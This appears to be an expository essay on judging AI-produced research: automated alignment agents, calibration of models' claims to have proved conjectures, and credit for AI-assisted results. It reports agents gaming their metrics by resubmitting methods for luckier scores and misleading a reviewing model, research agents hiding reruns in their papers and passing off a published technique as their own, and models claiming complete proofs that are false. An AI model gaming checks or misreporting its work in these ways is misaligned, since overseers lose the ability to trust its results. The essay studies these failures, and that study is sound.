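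Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, did this with a program he wrote himself. Valsorda, a cryptographer, had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier. His program reproduced the seeds of all five curves that NIST defined over prime fields:

| Curve | Starting time (UTC) | Position of the seed | Valid seeds skipped before it |
|---|---|---|---|
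| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The length of Claude's search does not affect this evidence. Even if Claude had tried a trillion generators, started each one at every second of 1997 and 1998, and taken 10,000 seeds from every start, its chance of matching a particular 160-bit seed by accident would have been less than one in $10^{24}$.

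The contribution is also easy to find, because it is just the name of a generator and a few starting times. An expert told to try `drand48` seeded from the clock would have had only about 63 million seconds to test in those two years. That hint is very short by Gowers's measure, yet the puzzle had lasted for decades. Readers need the transcript only to learn what led Claude to try this generator.

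Rerunning the generator doesn't fully explain the choice of seeds. Valsorda's program found about twice as many valid seeds as NIST and an earlier standard published, and he has no good explanation for why the others were left out. One possibility he raises is a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time.

This leaves only a little room for deliberate selection. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in the two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That gives about $2^{26}\times 2^4=2^{30}$ choices, or a billion. The best-known proposal for how the NSA could have planted a weakness needed $2^{70}$, about a trillion times as many.

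### Experiments and the number of attempts

In an experiment, the length of the search does matter, because every measurement includes some luck. If 150 useless methods are each measured with a standard error of two points, the best of them will typically appear to improve the score by about five points. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell how much of it is luck without knowing how many methods were tried.

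Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) faced this problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where they set AI agents to work on AI safety. They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods to reduce it and testing them on a small open model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

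Three to five benchmarks determined a method's score. On each of them, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, because one of the fractions is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting one badly designed benchmark.

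Other safeguards dealt with different ways to exploit the metric. The agents never saw the test questions. A program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. Another model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and it couldn't change the paper to invent a reason after seeing the result.

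The best protection was to test the methods on something the agents had not optimised. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose which leading methods to study further, so it could no longer test those methods independently. For an independent test, they used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. They also kept their gains on the hidden benchmark when applied to models up to 4.7 times larger.

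In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8. The best set brought that model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the Petri score was both what Sonnet 5 was trying to improve and how the result was measured.

### Comparing the agents with researchers

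Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas, trained a model with each one three times, and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best agent method beat the human ideas on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

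The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A fairer test would let the researchers revise their ideas as often as the agents did, but it would be expensive, at $150 an hour for a person and about $4 for an agent.

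A second comparison avoids most of these problems. Thirty runs began with a researcher's idea and thirty began with whatever the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point, at least where they could measure their progress on a benchmark.

The agents' contribution is harder to identify. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of their methods built on a published approach by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The methods became more complicated and scored better over time, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones scored little or no better. Some of the additions were therefore probably unnecessary.

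Researchers usually use an ablation to find out which part of a method produced a gain. They remove one part, retrain the model and see whether the gain disappears. This serves the same purpose as resampling a trace without one of its sentences, but it needs only the code, so an experimenter can identify the part that matters without finding when the agent thought of it.

### When the paper and the log disagree

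Reviewers still need the transcript to find out how the agents got their scores. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to search the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others had imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewing model. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the true number may be higher because the monitors can miss cases.

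Researchers can have good reason to repeat a run. Chen and colleagues ran the training for each human idea three times because one run can be misleading. Repetition becomes a problem when someone reports only the best score, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished paper whether this happened.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found examples by comparing agents' papers with their logs. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's technique achieved at most 15% of the original's gain after adjustments for training time and for improvements outside the task's scope, and Fable's achieved none.

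Both papers made the work look better than that. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its paper mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both papers also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect. They barely acknowledged earlier methods that the models had drawn on in their reasoning.

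A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but its training data had probably included the original paper. The model based its method on a partial copy of the published technique and did not name that technique in its write-up. In the log, it searched the code for the technique's initials, SDPO. Someone who read only the write-up could have mistaken the published idea for the model's own discovery.

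Few outsiders can make such comparisons. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix an experiment's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. Code lets a reader repeat the winning experiment, but it doesn't show how many others the agent ran first.

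Even a complete log can be hard to use. Ding and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which leading models identified the step that caused a multi-agent failure only about 14% of the time, though newer models may do better. Reruns are easier to find because a program can count how often an agent trained the same model and compare that with the number of runs reported in the paper.

Reviewing the paper alone is unreliable. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer's verdict cannot be trusted on its own, and adds a review of the files behind each paper.

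### Work that only experts can judge

Some research produces no number to recompute or effect to measure again. A program can't determine which of several true findings is important, or whether a proposal is worth a year of work. Finding the contribution in such research is a matter of judgement, and current models are not good at it.

The research group Epoch AI tests this by giving models work that its own staff do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score is the share of requirements met on a list that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

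In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, some of them newer, met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

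There were no passes partly because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. But the trouble with key findings matters for anyone who hopes to save time by asking the model what was important in a long transcript, because a model that favours its own work may recommend the wrong part.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only its summary might well have believed it. A reader could see in the log that the runs had hit the limit, and could repeat them with a higher limit to check whether the finding held. Readers can often test the facts behind a finding even when its importance is a matter of opinion.

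*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by having models choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would score at least that well about one time in 26, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often, so the result is only weak evidence that the best model could judge the proposals at all. When Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

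Such tests are also limited by their labels. People match the labels only 77% of the time, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. Years later, the experts could check which proposals had led to useful work, but they would learn little about the proposals nobody had pursued.

Results from other fields are more mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention claims, based on analyses, that AI now has better taste in experiments than human experts. These results can all be true, since designing a good study and choosing a question worth studying are different skills.

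Agreement between models and experts would not settle the matter either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes many tasks that people find hard to supervise, and that automating them could produce systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The research would look convincing, and every reviewer might approve it. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues studied only behaviours with existing benchmarks, so their agents' success is weak evidence of how they would do on questions that have no test.

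## Whether a model knows that it has succeeded

Readers could skip most of a long transcript if they could trust the model's claim to have solved the problem. A model can forecast its chance of success before it starts, remark while working that a lemma holds or that an approach will succeed, and make a success claim at the end, stating that it has a complete solution. A bad forecast wastes computing time, and a wrong remark does no harm if the model corrects it later. A wrong success claim wastes an expert's time or, if nobody checks it, puts a false theorem into circulation.

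### How to score confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should solve about 70% of the problems where it puts its chance of success at 70%. If a model puts its chances on four problems at 90%, 80%, 60% and 60%, it should solve about three. If it solves only the first, it is overconfident.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast, $p_i$, and the outcome, $y_i$, which is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one:

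$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0. The four forecasts score (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.36)/4, or about 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored if each had been 50%.

Expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into bands and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate, giving more weight to bands with more problems:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|$$

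With bands ten points wide, the gaps in the example are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the last counts twice, so the error is 0.525.

AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank the problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The example scores a perfect 1 because the solved problem had the highest forecast. A model can therefore be badly wrong about its chances and still rank the problems correctly.

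### Forecasts for a hundred conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues tested a model's forecasts of its own success on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. Half were little known and half somewhat better known. It gave a probability for each one, then worked on all of them until 1 September, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself that acted as researchers and reviewers.

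An audit removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, although it had listed five of these as open. Three were not clear true-or-false questions, and two had loopholes. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine. Other people settled three more, which count as failures for the model, and 75 stayed open.

The model's mean forecast was 0.617, so it should have solved about 54 problems. Its actual success rate was 0.103.

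| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, again worse than saying 50% every time. A forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The calibration error was 0.513, and the model was overconfident in every band.

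The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only a few problems might therefore do well to start with those with the highest forecasts.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Five of the nine solutions came from two families of related problems, where one idea settled several conjectures. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for these links, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. They also did not fix how much effort the model spent on each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it thought promising, that extra effort partly explains why its forecasts were accurate.

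The model's choice of problems may have made its overconfidence look worse. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates easiest will include many whose difficulty it underestimated. This effect seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 percentage points on its own. The study can't show how well the model forecasts its results on problems it expects to fail, since the model left those off the list.

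According to Khaitan and colleagues, a more specific cause is that the model often treated a reduction as a proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from some simpler statement, which still needs proving. For example, the model forecast an 85% chance of showing that a particular curved surface has "index four", meaning that there are four independent ways to deform the surface that reduce its area. It reduced the problem to two conditions on the signs of explicit quantities but didn't finish the proof. Its only attempt with a 90% forecast also ended in a reduction, to inequalities that it could not prove.

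### A wrong forecast is not a false claim

The model claimed no solution for the 75 problems that stayed open, and recorded its partial progress and the smallest remaining obstacle. It produced answers to 11 of the 92 problems that were open at the start, and nine of these settled the intended problem. Its announced answers were therefore much more reliable than the forecasts, which predicted success six times in ten when the actual rate was about one in ten.

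The checking procedure may be the main reason for this. A separate copy of the model had to approve each solution, and Lean later checked a formal version. The study doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how many false claims the reviewing copies rejected.

The other two answers exploited loopholes in the written questions. The question with a missing technical requirement asked whether a generalised surface that touches a smooth one extremely closely must lie inside it, but omitted the condition that the generalised surface's weights be whole numbers. The model took a flat plane and stacked infinitely many parallel planes above it, ever closer to it, giving the plane at height *h* a weight of $e^{-1/h^2}$. These weights shrink so fast near the base plane that the stack touches it as closely as the question requires without lying inside it.

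Khaitan and colleagues count both answers as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the total to 11 of 92 and lowered the AUROC on those problems from 0.718 to 0.660. A model's measured self-knowledge therefore depends partly on whether "solved" means answering the question as written or as intended.

### What models announced in First Proof

Success claims are easier to test on problems that someone has already solved. For the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose ten questions with proofs of roughly five pages or less. They tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's author commented on the best results.

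The sixth question is whether every network contains a large set of points with a certain property, where a constant *c* determines how large. Gemini claimed to have a proof but was very vague about how to finish it, and Daniel Spielman, who posed the question, doubted that the approach could work. ChatGPT wrote that it could not answer the question, but proved that *c* could be at most 1/2 if it existed. Neither model solved the problem, but only ChatGPT's answer made clear what had been proved and what remained open.

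The second question asks for a single function that works for every member of a large family. In some attempts, the model instead constructed a different function for each member, which is much easier and already known. It didn't always acknowledge that it had solved a weaker problem.

The attempt that OpenAI first trusted and later judged wrong was also at the second question. OpenAI still thought its attempts at questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct. These judgements came from people as well as the model, because OpenAI chose the best of several attempts for some problems and asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. They therefore show little about how well the model could judge its own work.

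The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and let no one intervene. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. A solution passed if it was "essentially flawless" or needed only minor revisions.

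| System | Solutions | Passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |

Technical faults corrupted Momus's run, so its result may understate what it can do. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the sixth problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have passed, since ChatGPT did. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" of the ten, although there is no seventh solution.

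Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. According to the editors' summaries, four of the 22 that failed were openly presented as incomplete or as having a gap. A fifth was labelled partial at the start but mostly read as if it were complete. If the other 34 were all presented as complete, half of those claims were right.

Some of the false claims would be easy to catch. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. On the fifth, ChatGPT claimed a complete and unconditional proof that a random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. The proof relied on a published result that holds for almost every starting point, but applied it as if it held for every one. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

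The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT may have encouraged such claims, because it included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". This left the model no obvious way to report failure, and the editors' summaries mention no admission of incompleteness in ChatGPT's five failed solutions. ProofCouncil and Moonshot used the same model, and each admitted a gap in one of its failed solutions. But their harnesses also did more checking, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

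### Steps that a model calls standard

A remark in a solution can be wrong even when the model has handled most other steps carefully. Khaitan and colleagues describe an experience familiar to mathematicians, in which a model announces a "wonderful insight" but hours of further work get no closer to a solution.

The referees in the second round repeatedly found that the systems explained routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest steps, sometimes saying that these followed from "standard arguments". ChatGPT's solution to the eighth problem, about matroids, covered the easy material at length but gave the crucial step one vague paragraph, which cited important works in the field that did not support the claim.

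In a similar case from the first round, ChatGPT's best attempt at the second question depended on showing that a certain integral is not zero. It cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result" that included a condition on the function in the integral. Paul Nelson, who set the question, explained that this condition can never hold. A reader short of time should therefore start with the steps where the problem is hard and the justification is short, and look up the reference for any result described as "standard".

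Small doubts about individual steps also add up, as they do for the facts behind a Danus theorem. A model that assigns 98% confidence to each of 50 independent steps should assign only about 36% to the whole proof. If it instead reports its confidence in a typical step, it will greatly overstate its chance of being right.

### Aletheia and the answers it held back

Google DeepMind built its mathematics agent, Aletheia, so that it could decline to answer. One part generates solutions and another checks them, and if none passes, the agent can return "No solution found". Feng, Jung and colleagues ran two versions, A and B, on the ten questions in FirstProof's first round (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). Both answered the same six questions and gave no answer to the other four.

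DeepMind reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten, because for each of the six questions most of the experts approved at least one answer. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer needs a different figure. The two versions gave 12 answers, of which experts approved nine:

| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question |
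| 7 | critically flawed | correct |
| 8 | inadequate | correct, by 5 votes to 2 |
| 9 | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct |

Aletheia returned no answer in 8 of its 20 attempts, and about 75% of the answers it did return were right. DeepMind's team acknowledges using its own expertise to choose the preferred answer to each question. That choice excluded the three wrong answers from the headline result.

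Before the experts saw the answers, Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed each one and labelled it correct, fixable or wrong. It rejected an answer to question 3. It labelled ten of the remaining 12 "correct", a label its instructions defined as "flawless", but experts approved only eight of those ten. It revised the two it labelled fixable, and one of these still had a fatal error.

That error, in version A's answer to question 7, came from a rule that is true in familiar cases. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so its Euler characteristic is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Reflecting every point through the centre swaps each corner, edge and face with the opposite one, so all three numbers are even, and so is the Euler characteristic. Aletheia applied this rule to spaces that may be infinite, where it can fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the question, gives an example in *First Proof* where the number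 corresponding to the Euler characteristic is 1.

Other AI checkers may also struggle with this error. Sun notes that counterexamples are hard to find on the web and that an unguided checker easily focuses on a different, harmless assumption in the same proof. It might then reject the proof for the wrong reason and still be marked correct in a test that scores only the verdict. To test for the real error, Sun added the missing assumption to the proof and removed a second argument that depended on the first.

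The experts split over question 8 for a different reason. They disagreed about whether the sketchier parts of the argument had enough detail to count as a proof, though none of them said the argument contained an error. A model could therefore have known everything about its own argument and still not have known whether it had succeeded.

Holding back can also leave solvable problems unanswered. Aletheia gave no answer to questions 4 and 6, which OpenAI's model probably solved. Feng and colleagues accept this tradeoff because expert time is scarce, and they think many researchers would prefer greater accuracy even if the model solved fewer problems.

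### Seven hundred Erdős problems

An earlier version of Aletheia had faced a harder test in December 2025, on problems that nobody had written down an answer to, as far as Bloom's website recorded. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave it all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Its own verifier judged 212 of the responses potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them:

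| Result | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Aletheia gave no answer for 488 problems, or 70%, and most of the answers it did give were still wrong. Five of the 13 good answers seemed to be new, though three of those settled only part of a problem. Of the other eight, five pointed to solutions already in the literature and three rediscovered known ones.

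The 50 misdirected answers often relied on a flaw in the wording or a term with more than one accepted meaning. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated it. Formal verification would not have helped, as with other questions about whether a statement matches what was intended.

Feng and colleagues spent more effort finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem than checking the mathematics. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they and outside experts looked further. A model's statement that it has solved an open problem is correct only if the proof is valid, the literature contains no earlier solution, and the problem solved is the one Erdős meant.

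### Why a claim can usually be wrong

Aletheia's answers were right 75% of the time on First Proof but only 31.5% of the time on the Erdős problems, even by the looser standard. The agent had improved between the two attempts, but the problems were also very different. Every First Proof question had a short proof that somebody already knew, while many of the Erdős problems may be far beyond current systems.

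The success rate matters because a model has more opportunities to make false claims when it usually fails. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts and 3% succeed. It claims success in 90% of its successes and 20% of its failures. That gives 27 true claims and 194 false ones, so a claim is right only about 12% of the time. In general, if *b* is the success rate, *s* the share of successes it claims and *f* the share of failures it claims, then

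$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{claim})=\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

If half the attempts succeed and the model behaves the same way, it makes 450 true claims and 100 false ones, so 82% of its claims are right. People who learn to trust a model on exercises will therefore trust it too much on open problems.

The hypothetical 20% is close to Aletheia's result on the Erdős problems. Assuming it had no correct solution to any of the 488 problems it didn't answer, it failed 625 problems and gave a flawed answer to 137 of them, or 22%.

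An independent checker helps a great deal. If it accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 95% of wrong ones, about 26 of the 27 true claims and 10 of the 194 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is right about 73% of the time. But if the checker shares the model's weaknesses and accepts half the false claims (97), a claim that passes is right only 21% of the time.

The more flawed proofs a model submits, the more likely even a good checker is to accept one. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of flawed proofs, independently each time, and a model submits 20 flawed proofs, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. On question 7 of First Proof, Aletheia needed more rounds than usual to get answers past its verifier, and one of the two that eventually passed had the Euler characteristic error. A single case can't show that the extra rounds caused the verifier to accept the error, but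 the number of rejected attempts is worth reporting along with the proof.

### The failed claims that nobody publishes

Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, has remarked that published successes hide failed claims. In the example with 1,000 attempts, suppose a company asks experts to check all 221 claims and publishes only the 27 that are right. A reader who sees only those results could easily conclude that the model is right whenever it announces a proof. If that reader then used the model without the experts, the model would be wrong seven out of eight times it announced a proof.

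On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues published their full figures for the Erdős problems. They point out that people who argue AI speeds up mathematics often present only the cases where it did. This leaves out the time spent checking wrong proofs, finding subtle errors and searching the literature for solutions that the AI may have reproduced.

OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted for its October release, which is a useful start. To estimate how far to trust the model's own claims, a reader would also need to know how many of the roughly 3,600 problems without a manuscript ended in a claimed solution that somebody rejected. The reader would need the same count for the model's failed runs on the unit distance problem. A number theorist could lose a week to a convincing false proof, while a run that reports failure does no harm.

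First Proof shows two ways to make selective reporting harder. In the first round, DeepMind's team emailed Aletheia's answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the official solutions were due, along with the team's own estimates of which were correct, so it could not revise those estimates later without anyone noticing. In the second round, the organisers ran every system and published all the solutions, logs and referee reports, including the rejections.

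### Why training may reward false claims

Labs often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for saying "I could not solve this." Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.02, so this training favours guessing over admitting failure.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite research that found this effect, in which training with right-or-wrong rewards worsened models' calibration. They also blame benchmarks, because developers who want high scores have the same incentive to make a model guess. The argument applies most directly to problems with short answers. For proofs, the reward depends on the grader, and a grader that sometimes accepts vague arguments would reward vagueness too.

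More direct measurements exist for instruction tuning, a different kind of training that teaches a model to follow requests and reply like an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this tuning. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of error.

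Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether the models favoured their own answers. They showed each model a question with one of the four possible answers and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Sometimes the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and sometimes as part of the user's message. The wording of the answer was identical, but the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident on average when it appeared to be their own. The researchers call this "ownership bias".

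The size of the bias varied a lot. For the larger Qwen model it reached 46 points when the model had to choose a phrase such as "very high", while for the larger Llama model it was only 2.5. These are small or medium-sized models answering exam questions, so the figures may not apply to a frontier model that has worked on a proof for days. However, Epoch AI found that newer models prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests a similar bias.

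### Remedies that people have tried

The easiest remedy follows from the last experiment and requires no retraining. If a user pastes the model's answer into a new message as their own and asks how likely it is to be right, the model tends to be less confident. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, this reduced calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. But lowering every estimate by the same amount would also improve an overconfident model's calibration, without helping it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone choosing which of 50 claimed proofs to read would benefit only if the estimates got better at ranking correct proofs above incorrect ones.

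Changing the reward deals with the cause more directly. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an admission of failure earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*. A model with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 only when it is more than 90% sure. Another option is to ask for a probability *q* and base the reward on the Brier score. The expected penalty is

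$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The model then does best by stating its true chance of being right.

Results so far are mixed. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning that encourages models to express uncertainty reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" can also make it withhold answers it knows. These rewards still require someone to check whether the answer was right, which takes much more work for a 60-page proof than for a number.

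Separate checkers have the most supporting evidence in research mathematics. Aletheia's verifier held back most of its Erdős answers, and Danus relies on a separate verifier for every fact it records. The second round of First Proof allows a rough cost comparison, because ProofCouncil mainly used the same model as the plain ChatGPT runs. On the nine problems both answered, ProofCouncil passed six and ChatGPT four. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a cost of about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for a single ChatGPT query.

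ProofCouncil also described one of its three failed solutions as incomplete. It therefore claimed success on at most eight of the nine problems, and six of those solutions passed. ChatGPT passed on four of the same problems and was not reported to have called any of its five failures incomplete. If it claimed that all nine solutions were complete, it was right 44% of the time, compared with at least 75% for ProofCouncil. Nine problems are far too few to establish either rate. But an expert who spends a day refuting a false proof would probably think it worth paying another $338 to avoid one.

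## Who gets credit

Everyone can agree that a proof is right and still argue about whose it is. Part of the trouble is that "credit" can mean any of five things:

- Priority belongs to whoever proved the result first.
- Authorship belongs to whoever's name is on the paper.
- Responsibility falls on whoever has to answer questions about the paper, and correct or withdraw it if it is wrong.
- Acknowledgement goes to the earlier work that the paper names as its sources.
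- Causal contribution is whatever made the result more likely, whether or not the paper mentions it.

When AI agents do much of the work, credit for finding a result first, authorship of the paper and responsibility for it can each go to someone different. A mathematician who works alone usually has all three, so nobody needs to separate them.

### Who proved what first

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year trying to show that the equations of fluid motion can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite in a finite time. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August 2026 they found a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. They had verified it in Lean by 22 August, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Buckmaster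 called the AI-written text "the most horrendous" he had ever read, so the pair held it back to write a clearer version.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". The agents had a Navier–Stokes proof by 5 September. The pair published their results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own the next day.

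| Result | Who had it first | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | proved 15 August, public 7 September |
| Euler, no force | OpenAI | proved in early September, announced 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI | proved 5 September, announced 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | public 20 November |

The two sides hardly disagree about these dates. OpenAI concedes that the pair's result on the forced Euler equations came first. The technology news site TNW noted that when OpenAI first described its own result to reporters, the pair's preprints and Lean code were already public and OpenAI's proof was not.

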